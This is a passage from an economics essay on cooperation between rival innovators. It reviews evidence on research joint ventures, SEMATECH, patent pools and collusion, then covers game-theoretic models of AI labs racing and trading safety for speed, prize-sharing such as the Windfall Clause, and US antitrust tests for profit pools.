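Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The results about racing come from a later search through 2,888 choices by 338 participants, so they need confirming in a new experiment.

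The clearest of these results is that, for a player who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development nearly doubled if its rival had just chosen unsafe. But in a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised its odds of choosing unsafe development by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, if anything.

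The danger in this game also falls only on the player who takes the risk, whereas much of the worry about AI is that one company's risks will harm everyone else. In both experiments, players who tied split the prize, but players could not agree in advance that the winner would pay the loser. The experiments therefore don't test whether pooling the prize in this way would have slowed them down.

### Why government-backed ventures earned so little

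Field studies examine real cooperation, but they cannot show what the same firms would have done without it. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) studies ventures funded by the US government's Advanced Technology Program. The program paid half the cost of research that its officials thought companies would not do by themselves. In 2004, 397 firms from 142 ventures answered a survey about the results.

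The ventures began between 1991 and 2001. By the time of the survey, new products had earned the average firm only 9 percent of what the venture had budgeted per firm, and about four in five firms had earned nothing. To recover their costs, ignoring interest, the ventures needed future revenues 13 times as large as their revenues so far. The oldest ventures, which had had at least nine years to earn revenue, still needed almost nine times their revenues so far.

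Adams and Link blame rivalry between the partners. Firms cooperated on the research but developed products separately, apparently to avoid splitting the revenue. A firm's revenue tended to be lower when its partners put more of their own money into the project, as one would expect if former partners were competing for the same customers. Almost a third of the firms reported that the venture had left new intellectual property unprotected, and these firms obtained fewer patents.

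Adams and Link expect ventures between suppliers and customers to do better than ventures between rivals, because a supplier sells more when its customer's new product does well, which gives the two less reason for conflict. The survey only partly supports this. Firms whose most important partner was a customer earned more than other firms, but those whose most important partner was a supplier did not. Firms whose most important partner was a competitor did not do measurably worse, but there were only about 19 of them, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

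Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell how much of the poor performance was due to cooperation. The program deliberately chose research with low expected profits, and similar projects might have earned just as little if single firms had run them. The findings fit the theory that partners who compete for customers gain less from a shared discovery, but they can't show how large that effect is.

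### Did SEMATECH save research or lose it?

In 1987, 14 American semiconductor companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium that worked on better ways to manufacture chips. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid almost half. The members kept their own laboratories and continued to compete with one another.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether membership in SEMATECH changed how much companies spent on research. They had data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 members. After SEMATECH began, the members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales. The other firms' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

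Some of that difference could come from young firms entering the industry. After allowing for firms' ages, their past spending and conditions in each year, Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. That was about $300 million a year for the members in the sample.

Such a cut could be beneficial if SEMATECH did work that each member would otherwise have done for itself, because the members could then learn just as much for less money. Irwin and Klenow favour this explanation. They asked all 14 companies, and five replied. Two said SEMATECH had made their research more efficient and so allowed them to spend less, and three said it had not changed their spending.

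But the members would also have spent less if they had dropped useful research because they no longer feared that a rival would do it first. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, partners with joint budgets do this when little of their research leaks. Irwin and Klenow did not test the two explanations against each other.

Productivity could help show whether the members had given up valuable work, since it should eventually suffer if they had. Irwin and Klenow's estimates range from a slight fall in members' productivity growth to a rise of almost six percentage points a year, and none differs clearly from zero. Members' profits did rise by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with other firms. This is several times what they seem to have saved on research, so other things probably helped too.

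Even the size of the cut is uncertain. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the analysis with the original data and could not reproduce many of the published figures. One published estimate, a cut of about one percentage point, came out close to zero, although another, of about 1.5 points, held up. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors.

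Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. SEMATECH's members still seemed to have reduced their research somewhat, but the estimates were imprecise and changed with the choice of firms and years. The larger sample did not settle the question, perhaps because SEMATECH kept changing, moving from experiments in its own facility towards paying equipment makers to develop better machines.

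Flamm and Wang also explain how a venture that eliminates duplication can still raise total spending. Suppose two companies must complete the same three preliminary projects before either can develop its own product. If each has to pay for all three, neither product may be worth the cost. Sharing the preliminary work may make both products worthwhile, and the companies may then spend more on research in total.

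Many members must have found SEMATECH valuable, because the members kept paying for it after the government subsidy ended in 1996. But companies would also pay for an organisation that merely let them compete less hard.

Flamm and Wang describe a study by Horrigan, who found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but did little for members that only made chips. This is what one would expect if competition passed most of the savings on to chip buyers. Some companies outside SEMATECH also seemed to benefit, which suggests that its results spilled over.

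### Do ventures help members collude?

Research joint ventures bring competitors together regularly, which could make it easier for them to fix prices. Researchers can't measure this effect just by counting known price-fixing cases among venture members, because the most successful conspiracies go undetected.

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) tests indirectly whether firms use research joint ventures to collude. In 1993, the US Department of Justice made it much easier for the first member of a cartel to confess and escape prosecution. Applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Price-fixing became riskier because any partner might now confess, but the benefits of joint research stayed the same. If firms were joining ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have affected their decisions to join.

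Sovinsky used data on ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. After the change, the average probability that a firm would join a venture fell by 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners.

These results are consistent with firms joining partly to collude. They don't show how many ventures actually fixed prices, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how one defines each firm's market, with estimates for telecommunications ranging from 20 to 94 percent. Sovinsky also chose three industries with a history of antitrust suits involving venture members, so collusion may be less common in other industries. Some honest firms may also have stayed away because the new policy made any meeting between rivals look riskier.

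In *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014), Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts use market shares to detect collusion. A venture that makes its members more efficient should help them win customers. If the members use it to raise prices together, they will lose customers to outside firms, so a fall in their market share is a sign of collusion.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts found this sign in large networks of direct competitors, where firms belonged to several ventures at once. Ventures between firms that did not compete made their members more efficient. Like Sovinsky's results, this suggests that an authority should worry less about joint research itself than about which firms do it together and how often the same rivals meet.

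### When rivals pool their patents

Rivals can also cooperate after making their discoveries by forming a patent pool, in which they license their patents as a package rather than share a prize. A pool can end lawsuits and make it cheaper to build on existing inventions, but it may also give members less reason to improve on one another's technology.

*Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) studied the first patent pool in the United States, which sewing-machine makers ran from 1856 to 1877. While the pool existed, its members patented less and the machines' sewing speed improved more slowly. Progress picked up again after the pool ended, so the pool seems to have held back real improvements. The drop in patenting alone would be weaker evidence, because members might only have stopped needing patents to use against each other in court.

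In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2016), Lampe and Moser looked at 20 industries in the 1930s, when the US government was unusually tolerant of pools. Patenting fell by about 16 percent after firms formed a pool, mainly in fields where the pool combined competing technologies. Firms in those fields would otherwise have had the strongest reason to outdo each other.

### Do real industries do too much research?

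A fall in research is bad for the public only if the research was worth its cost. If the sewing-machine makers had been racing wastefully, for example, customers might have lost little when the makers' research slowed down. To judge an agreement, it would help to know whether firms usually do too much research or too little.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001 to separate two effects of one firm's research on others. They measured technological similarity by the fields in which companies patented, and how directly companies competed by the markets in which they sold. Research by companies with similar technology raised a firm's market value, while research by companies selling similar products lowered it.

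The second effect drives Loury's race, in which each firm gains partly at its rivals' expense. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that this effect was real but smaller than the benefits of spillovers. They estimated that additional research returned about 55 percent to society and 21 percent to the company that paid for it. In 2019, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen used later data to update these estimates to about 60 percent for society and 15 percent for the company.

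Mansfield's case studies used a different method but gave similar figures. Case studies may favour inventions that succeeded, and the statistical estimates depend on how well patent fields capture who learns from whom. But all three sets of estimates show a large gap between social and private returns.

These estimates suggest that the last dollar companies spend on research brings society a good return, so American companies as a whole probably do too little research.

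Some industries could still race wastefully despite this average. In the made-up race between two firms for a $100 million prize, suppose the discovery is worth twice the prize to society. When the firms stop spending more to go faster, another dollar would bring society only 28 cents, because the discovery is already close and the dollar would barely hasten it. The firm that spent the dollar would get it all back, but 86 cents would come out of its rival's expected winnings.

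Suppose that races like this account for a tenth of all research, and that another dollar spent on the rest brings society $1.60. An extra dollar spread evenly over all research would then bring society about $1.47, a return of 47 percent. An economist could correctly conclude from that average alone that the country should do more research, but not that it would gain even more if the racing firms also did less.

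Research that is wasteful for the competing firms can also be valuable to others. Two drug companies may take business from each other with their research while a company in a different industry learns something useful from both. If outsiders learn enough, the race may be slower than is best for society, even if it looks frantic to the firms in it.

An industry can do too much research on a familiar method and too little on the alternatives at the same time, as competitors do in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

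We therefore can't tell from economy-wide estimates whether a particular agreement is good for the public. But the estimates suggest that if all we know about an industry is that its firms want to do less research, the public is more likely to lose than gain. So the firms would need to show that their race is an exception, for example because they are repeating one another's work or because the speed itself is dangerous.

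## Sharing the prize in models of the AI race

In an ordinary patent race, haste wastes money. In a race to build very powerful AI, it may also raise the risk of a disaster that ruins every competitor, including the careful ones. If so, slowing down has a benefit that models of ordinary patent races leave out.

Suppose each of three AI companies expects to be worth $100 billion if all goes well. One of them can speed up, but doing so would add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that would destroy all three. The added risk lowers each company's expected value by $1 billion. The $2 billion lost by the other two is the *hazard externality*. If the company gains $1.5 billion from the extra speed, it will go ahead, although the added risk costs the three companies $3 billion in total.

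An AI company has two bad reasons to hurry. It may win a prize that would otherwise have gone to a rival, and it ignores the danger to others. Prize-sharing weakens only the first, so how much it can help depends on how much of the haste comes from the prize.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which measures how fast it could go without precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

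Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Enmity*, e, measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster, so a rival's success is worth 1 − e. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster when e = 1, as it would if the winner took the whole prize and the losers cared only about the prize.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader chooses a safety level of x. The second team can overtake only if it chooses a safety level below x minus the lead. Winning that way is worth at most x − lead, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)x. Overtaking therefore pays if

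x − lead > (1 − e)x, which is the same as x > lead/e

The leader can take precautions up to that point without losing its place, so

winner's safety = lead/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level is only 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the same leader could choose a safety level of 0.6.

Suppose there are two teams and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Small leads are then more common than large ones, and the average lead is one third. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is e − e²/3, which is 67 percent at e = 1 and 42 percent at e = 0.5.

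With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 83 percent, because the best two teams are usually closer together. The risk falls if skill matters more than haste. If the two teams' capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, for example, the risk would be 42 percent instead of 67, because leads would be larger and cutting corners would be less likely to change the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that a race can be safer when the teams know less about capabilities. If the two teams knew nothing about anybody's capability, including their own, both would choose a safety level of one half, and the risk would be 50 percent. Teams that know their relative positions take fewer precautions on average, because many discover that a rival is close.

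### Promising part of the winnings away

One way to reduce enmity is to make losing less bad. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Under it, AI developers would promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model to study how such a promise would change the race.

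Let t be the share of the prize that the winner must donate. Let d measure how much the firms dislike the recipients, on the same scale as enmity. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the AI works, the outcome is worth

- 1 − td to the winner
- 1 − td − (1 − t)e to each loser

Everyone values the donation equally, so only the undonated part of the prize separates winning from losing. Dividing that gap by the winner's payoff gives the *effective enmity*:

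e(1 − t)/(1 − td)

Suppose e = 1, the firms pledge half of the prize and d = 0.2. Effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56, and the risk of disaster falls from 67 to about 45 percent. The pledge also raises the expected payoff of each of the two firms from 0.17 to 0.36, because the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize.

The same formula can describe a pool between two firms. Each firm gets back half of whatever goes into the pool, so pooling works like a donation with d = 0.5. Pooling half of the prize would reduce the risk to 52 percent.

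In this model, pledging to share the whole prize is safest, because no firm then gains by cutting corners. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.8. Pooling everything made the firms too slow in the made-up race for $100 million, but that problem doesn't arise here because somebody always builds the AI, delay carries no penalty and research is free, so no firm has a reason to leave the work to the others.

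Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In the example, two firms would rather pledge the whole prize than nothing if d is below 0.83. In a safer race, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 2, they would prefer this only if d were below 0.4.

To get everyone to join, Bova, Müller and Harack suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. In an ordinary pool, each firm would prefer that the others sign without it. Under the all-must-sign rule, a firm that refuses faces the original dangerous race. But any competitor could also block the agreement, either because it cares little about the danger or because it is holding out for better terms.

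A firm's willingness to sign may also depend on what it knows. A firm that knows it is far ahead may still sign, because its own lack of caution could ruin it, whereas in an ordinary race it would have little reason to promise its rivals anything. Suppose the leader is ahead by one third and e = 1. Without a pledge, its safety level and its expected payoff are both 0.33. If d is 0.2, a pledge of 71 percent of the prize is just enough to let it take full precautions without losing its lead, and its expected payoff rises to 0.86.

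A firm that pledged everything before the race would want to reduce the pledge to 71 percent once it learned it had this lead. But it would still prefer the full pledge, worth 0.8, to no pledge. Only a firm with a lead above 0.8 would want to cancel, and a lead that large occurs 4 percent of the time in the example. Bova, Müller and Harack therefore expect firms that pledge early to keep the clause as they learn more, at least until somebody wins.

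### How the prize speeds up Gan's race

Neither of these models includes time, so they can't show how much longer a safer race would take. Gan models a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. It puts 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. If the labs go slower, they know more about safety by the time they build the most dangerous systems, but they also spend more months with systems that are already risky. The first effect is larger in Gan's main example. If safety research taught the labs nothing, going slower would only add to the danger.

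Each lab has a business that it keeps no matter who wins, and all the labs compete for one additional prize. Arriving first helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything all of them have.

For example, suppose there are three labs, each with a business worth $100 billion, and a prize of $300 billion. If they arrive together, each has a one-third chance of the prize and an expected payoff of $200 billion, leaving out the danger and the wait. A lab that arrives a month earlier than the others gains in two ways:

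- It gets its money sooner. At an interest rate of r = 0.25 percent a month, this is worth 0.25 percent of its payoff.
- Its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to about 35 percent. This is worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of its payoff.

With n labs, the second gain is κ(n − 1)q/n, where κ, the *contest sensitivity*, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and q is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. In the example, q is one half and κ is 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

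Haste also adds danger. Let D be the share of every lab's expected payoff that the added danger would destroy if they all arrived a month sooner. When only one lab speeds up by a month, it adds D/n. The lab stops speeding up when this cost equals its gain:

D/n = r + κ(n − 1)q/n

Multiplying by n gives what Gan calls the *racing hurdle*:

D = nr + κ(n − 1)q

In the example, this is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If one rule set every lab's speed, no lab could gain a head start and the labs would take all the danger into account, so they would stop at D = r, or 0.25 percent. Racing labs therefore accept 33 times as much danger for each month they save.

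The results for three labs are:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with half the contest sensitivity | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even with these deep cuts, the labs could do a lot of research with a small share of the computing power available in five years, because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the risk would still be 47 percent.

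### What sharing the prize could achieve

Gan does not study prize-sharing, but the third row of the table suggests its likely effect. In that row there is no contest, so each lab has a one-third chance of the prize however fast it goes. A lab that cares only about its average payoff values this chance as much as a guaranteed third of the prize. Pooling the whole prize should therefore lengthen the takeoff period to 55 months and reduce the risk to 12 percent.

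If the labs pool a fraction s, a head start can win them only the rest of the prize, and the racing hurdle becomes

nr + (1 − s)κ(n − 1)q

Pooling half of the prize lowers the hurdle as much as halving the contest sensitivity does, which gives a takeoff period of 29 months and a risk of 49 percent.

A half pool reduces risk by 26 percentage points, a full pool by 63, and the common rule by 69. The full pool falls 6 points short of the common rule because labs that share the prize equally still ignore most of the danger they create for one another (the hazard externality).

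Full pooling works better here than in the made-up race because Gan's labs can't gain by free-riding on one another's research. They already own their computing power, and their payoffs don't include the revenue they could earn by using it for customers, so research costs them nothing. A lab also collects nothing until its own AI arrives, so it can't sit idle and profit from another lab's success.

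In practice, AI research is very expensive, and a pool would pay the losers when the winner succeeded, so labs that pooled the whole prize would have an extra reason to slow down. Some slowing would help by offsetting the hazard externality, but with many labs, pooling could stop research that was worth its danger.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate racing from the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. Gan also calculates the opposite order. If each lab first had to count all the danger it creates, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 2.75 percent and the risk from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest afterwards would lower the risk to 6 percent, so the contest would account for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

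The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same chance of a prize. The 91 percent figure applies to an agreement that only shares the prize, because nothing else about the race would change. If a law already made labs pay for the danger they create, a pool would have less risk left to remove.

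A pool also has less risk to remove when the race is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. Removing only the contest would lower it to about 10 percent, which closes 69 percent of the gap. If the contest is removed last instead of first, it accounts for 20 percent of the gap, and the average of the two orders is 44 percent.

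Gan's explanation of the race fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Labs would then put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest, because they want their money sooner and ignore most of the danger. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys don't ask about a takeoff at full speed.

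The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan assumes that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and then chooses the contest sensitivity that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race this fast and dangerous, but it can't show that real labs are racing for the prize.

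The common rule is also best only for the labs. Gan leaves out the customers who would wait years longer for better AI and the people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm. Counting the customers' wait would favour a faster pace, while counting the harm to people outside the labs would favour a slower one.

### Restraint, audits and open research

In Gan's model, a single lab that slows down by itself achieves fairly little of the reduction in risk that a shared prize can bring. When one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

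Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

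In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab slows down depends on the size of the prize relative to the businesses that labs keep whoever wins. Rivals tend to slow down too if the prize is relatively large, and to speed up if it is small. A lab that slows down alone therefore risks making its rivals speed up if they see the prize as small, whereas sharing the prize gives every lab less reason to hurry.

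In both models, the race is safer with fewer competitors. In Gan's, the risk is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four. A joint venture that turned three competing labs into two might therefore reduce the danger almost as much as pooling half of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Once the industry exceeds a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

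Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that giving each firm more to spend always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, since a firm that values the outcome will spend part of the money on safety. A government limit on computing power could then make AGI less safe.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because a lab would gain as much from a head start as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50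 to 75 percent, undoing part of the gain. Under a common rule, with the same share used for safety, the risk would be about 4 percent.

The model's other solution is for every lab to publish its capabilities findings immediately. This would remove the contest, because no lab could get ahead, and it would also remove the hazard externality. With three labs, one lab's extra research would speed up its own arrival by only a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add only a third as much danger. Each lab would therefore weigh benefit against danger in the same proportion as a common rule does, and all the labs would slow to the common rule's pace.

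Joint-venture partners who share results but set separate budgets also do less research. This hurt customers when the research was meant to make products cheaper, but it is useful when research creates a shared danger. In practice, labs could publish late or keep some research private, which would bring back part of the race. Gan also leaves out what foreign competitors might do with the published findings.

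### When rivals can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, so nobody can punish a lab for breaking a voluntary promise to go slowly. This is partly why such promises fail in the model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger until the more advanced firm's capability passes it. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

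For example, suppose a firm working at full speed raises its own profit by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, while the safety threshold advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow by 2.5 percent and there is no danger. Let the risk of disaster be constant whenever a firm is beyond the threshold. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, there are then three possibilities:

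| Yearly risk beyond the threshold | What the firms can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Race |
| 2.5% to 5% | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% | Keep pace with safety |

In the lowest range, both firms do better if both race than if both go slowly. Prize-sharing can't fix this, because it only helps firms reach a speed they jointly prefer. If the public has much more to lose from a disaster than the firms do, someone else must limit their speed.

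In the middle range, both firms would be better off going slowly, and they can do so without paying each other. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and threatens to race if the other speeds up. When the danger is above 5 percent, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

The threat in the middle range works only if firms can see their rivals' progress. AI companies often have internal systems more advanced than the ones they sell. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. If that delay is too long, the firms can no longer keep each other to a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

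By contrast, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warn that information can make a race more dangerous. Teams in their model choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make a team less careful. When firms can keep adjusting their precautions, they can also use this knowledge to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harder case in which a firm that stops can never restart. If firms observe each other poorly, a firm that stops may be left behind long before its rival notices and stops too, so both may race until disaster strikes. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, this is the only possible outcome.

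In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, firms are more careful when the danger is greater. That isn't true in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which studies when to release a powerful AI during a race that is already under way. If a rival's release would cause the same catastrophe, a company suffers the loss whether it goes first or second. The loss cancels out when the company compares the two, so even the threat of an enormous catastrophe doesn't make it wait.

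Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan about whether one company's restraint makes anyone safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because the leading firm determines the danger and its rival may slow down in return. If companies believe that a rival will release a dangerous system anyway, Tan's reasoning is closer to their situation, and warnings about the danger will not be enough to stop them. Tan finds that either sharing a large enough part of the prize or making companies pay enough for the harm they cause would stop them from releasing AI when they expect doing so to leave them worse off. Tan recommends combining the two.

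### Prizes that cannot be divided

Sharing works in these models only if the winner can hand over part of the prize. It is easy to imagine a winner sharing profits. But Tan assumes that the first to build AGI would gain military, political and economic dominance over everyone else, which would be hard to share.

Bova and colleagues suggest the prize could include market share or economic power, but they assume it can be divided. If half of the prize is power that the winner can't give away, the firms can pledge at most the other half. In the earlier example with e = 1 and d = 0.2, the risk of disaster then can't fall below about 45 percent. In Gan's model, the labs' best option would be the half pool, with a risk of 49 percent.

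Doubts about payment have a similar effect. Bova, Müller and Harack report O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a company with enormous winnings might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. If Gan's labs thought the winner was only 50 percent likely to pay, a full pool would slow them no more than a half pool they trusted completely. Bova, Müller and Harack reply that firms gain so much from the agreement that they have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, though there may not be any.

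In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper about races between countries, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for an agreement that doesn't need a court to enforce it. They explain why simply paying a follower to stay out of the race can fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up. If it pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing.

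Stafford and Trager propose instead that the leader share some of its technology and the follower agree not to pursue the most powerful system. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Each transfer keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

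When winning matters a great deal, this bargain may work only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both sides accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the follower would rather try to win, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather not share its technology. Even when the bargain works, the leader doesn't share its last discovery, so the follower gets useful technology but is still exposed to whatever power the winner gains.

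## What antitrust law says about research agreements between competitors

Companies, unlike countries, can usually ask a court to enforce their agreements. If antitrust law forbids an agreement, courts will not enforce it, and the companies may have to pay fines or damages. American and European law both treat genuine research ventures favourably, but treat agreements that merely weaken competition with suspicion. A prize pool may attract that suspicion because it slows a race by weakening competition.

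### The two American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, read literally, prohibits every agreement that restrains trade. Courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw most business. For example, a company that promises its whole output to one customer can no longer sell to another. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this reasoning in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

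The *per se rule* makes some types of agreement illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Price-fixing is the standard example, and dividing up territories is another. Courts add a new type only when they have seen enough cases to be confident that they would find it illegal after a full inquiry.

Under the *rule of reason*, the default test, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, and the court weighs that harm against any legitimate justification. This takes far more evidence than the per se rule, such as market data and expert testimony, so the choice of test often matters as much as the facts. Courts can also take a "quick look" and condemn an agreement without a full market study if anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that it would hurt customers.

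Section 1 applies only to agreements. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court noted that antitrust law does not prohibit an engineer from independently declining to negotiate over price. A company that slows its own research without agreeing with a rival to do so is in the same position.

### Profit pools

In 1940, the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, stopped competing for business. The *Star* was profitable, but the *Citizen* was losing money. They kept separate newsrooms but moved printing, advertising and distribution into a jointly owned company, which set prices for both. The owners pooled all profits, split them in a fixed ratio and promised not to start any competing business in the county. Their combined annual pre-tax profit rose from about $28,000 in 1940 to $1.7 million in 1964.

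In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court found the antitrust violations plain enough for the government to win this part of its case without a trial. It held that pooling profits in a fixed ratio "at least reduces incentives to compete", which a prize pool is designed to do.

The ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat a prize pool on its own, because the newspapers had also fixed prices and agreed not to compete with each other. The trial court found provisions of the agreement illegal per se, but the Supreme Court applied that label only to the price-fixing.

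The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was more cautious in *California v. Safeway* (2011). In 2003, supermarket chains in Southern California expected a strike and feared that the union would picket only some of them. They agreed that any chain whose sales rose above its usual share during the strike would pay 15 percent of the extra revenue to the others. An executive explained that 15 percent was roughly the profit on each additional dollar of sales. So a chain that won customers from another gave up about all the immediate profit from them, as it would under full pooling. When the strike ended after four and a half months, one chain, Ralphs, owed the others $146 million.

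California argued that this agreement was like the one in Tucson. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the agreement was temporary and covered only part of the market. A shopper who switched stores during the strike might never switch back, so each chain still had a reason to keep its customers. The chains also competed with outsiders such as Costco and Trader Joe's, although the chains in the agreement had well over half of the grocery market in Los Angeles and more than two thirds in San Diego.

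The court therefore required a full inquiry under the rule of reason. California had agreed to forgo that inquiry in order to get a quick appeal, so nobody knows whether the grocers would have won. One judge in the majority had "strong doubts" that the chains' incentive to compete was undiminished. Three of the eleven judges would have allowed the agreement to be condemned on a quick look, and the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, had urged the court to take that view, as Brunell recounts in *Ninth Circuit Gets It Half Right*.

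A prize pool partly resembles both cases. It ends when somebody wins, and courts have little experience with such pools, which is a reason not to apply the per se rule. But the supermarkets still had future customers to compete for. In a winner-takes-all race there may be no later sales to protect, so pooling the prize weakens the firms' main incentive. Courts seem more likely to apply the rule of reason to a pool that covers only the prize and leaves prices alone, but the firms would then have to explain why weakening that incentive was good for competition.

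### Joint ventures under the 1984 Act

Research ventures have firmer protection under the National Cooperative Research Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop technical standards in 2004. The statute is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993.

The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason and to consider competition in research as well as in products. A court can still find the venture illegal. A venture gets this protection whether or not it notifies anybody.

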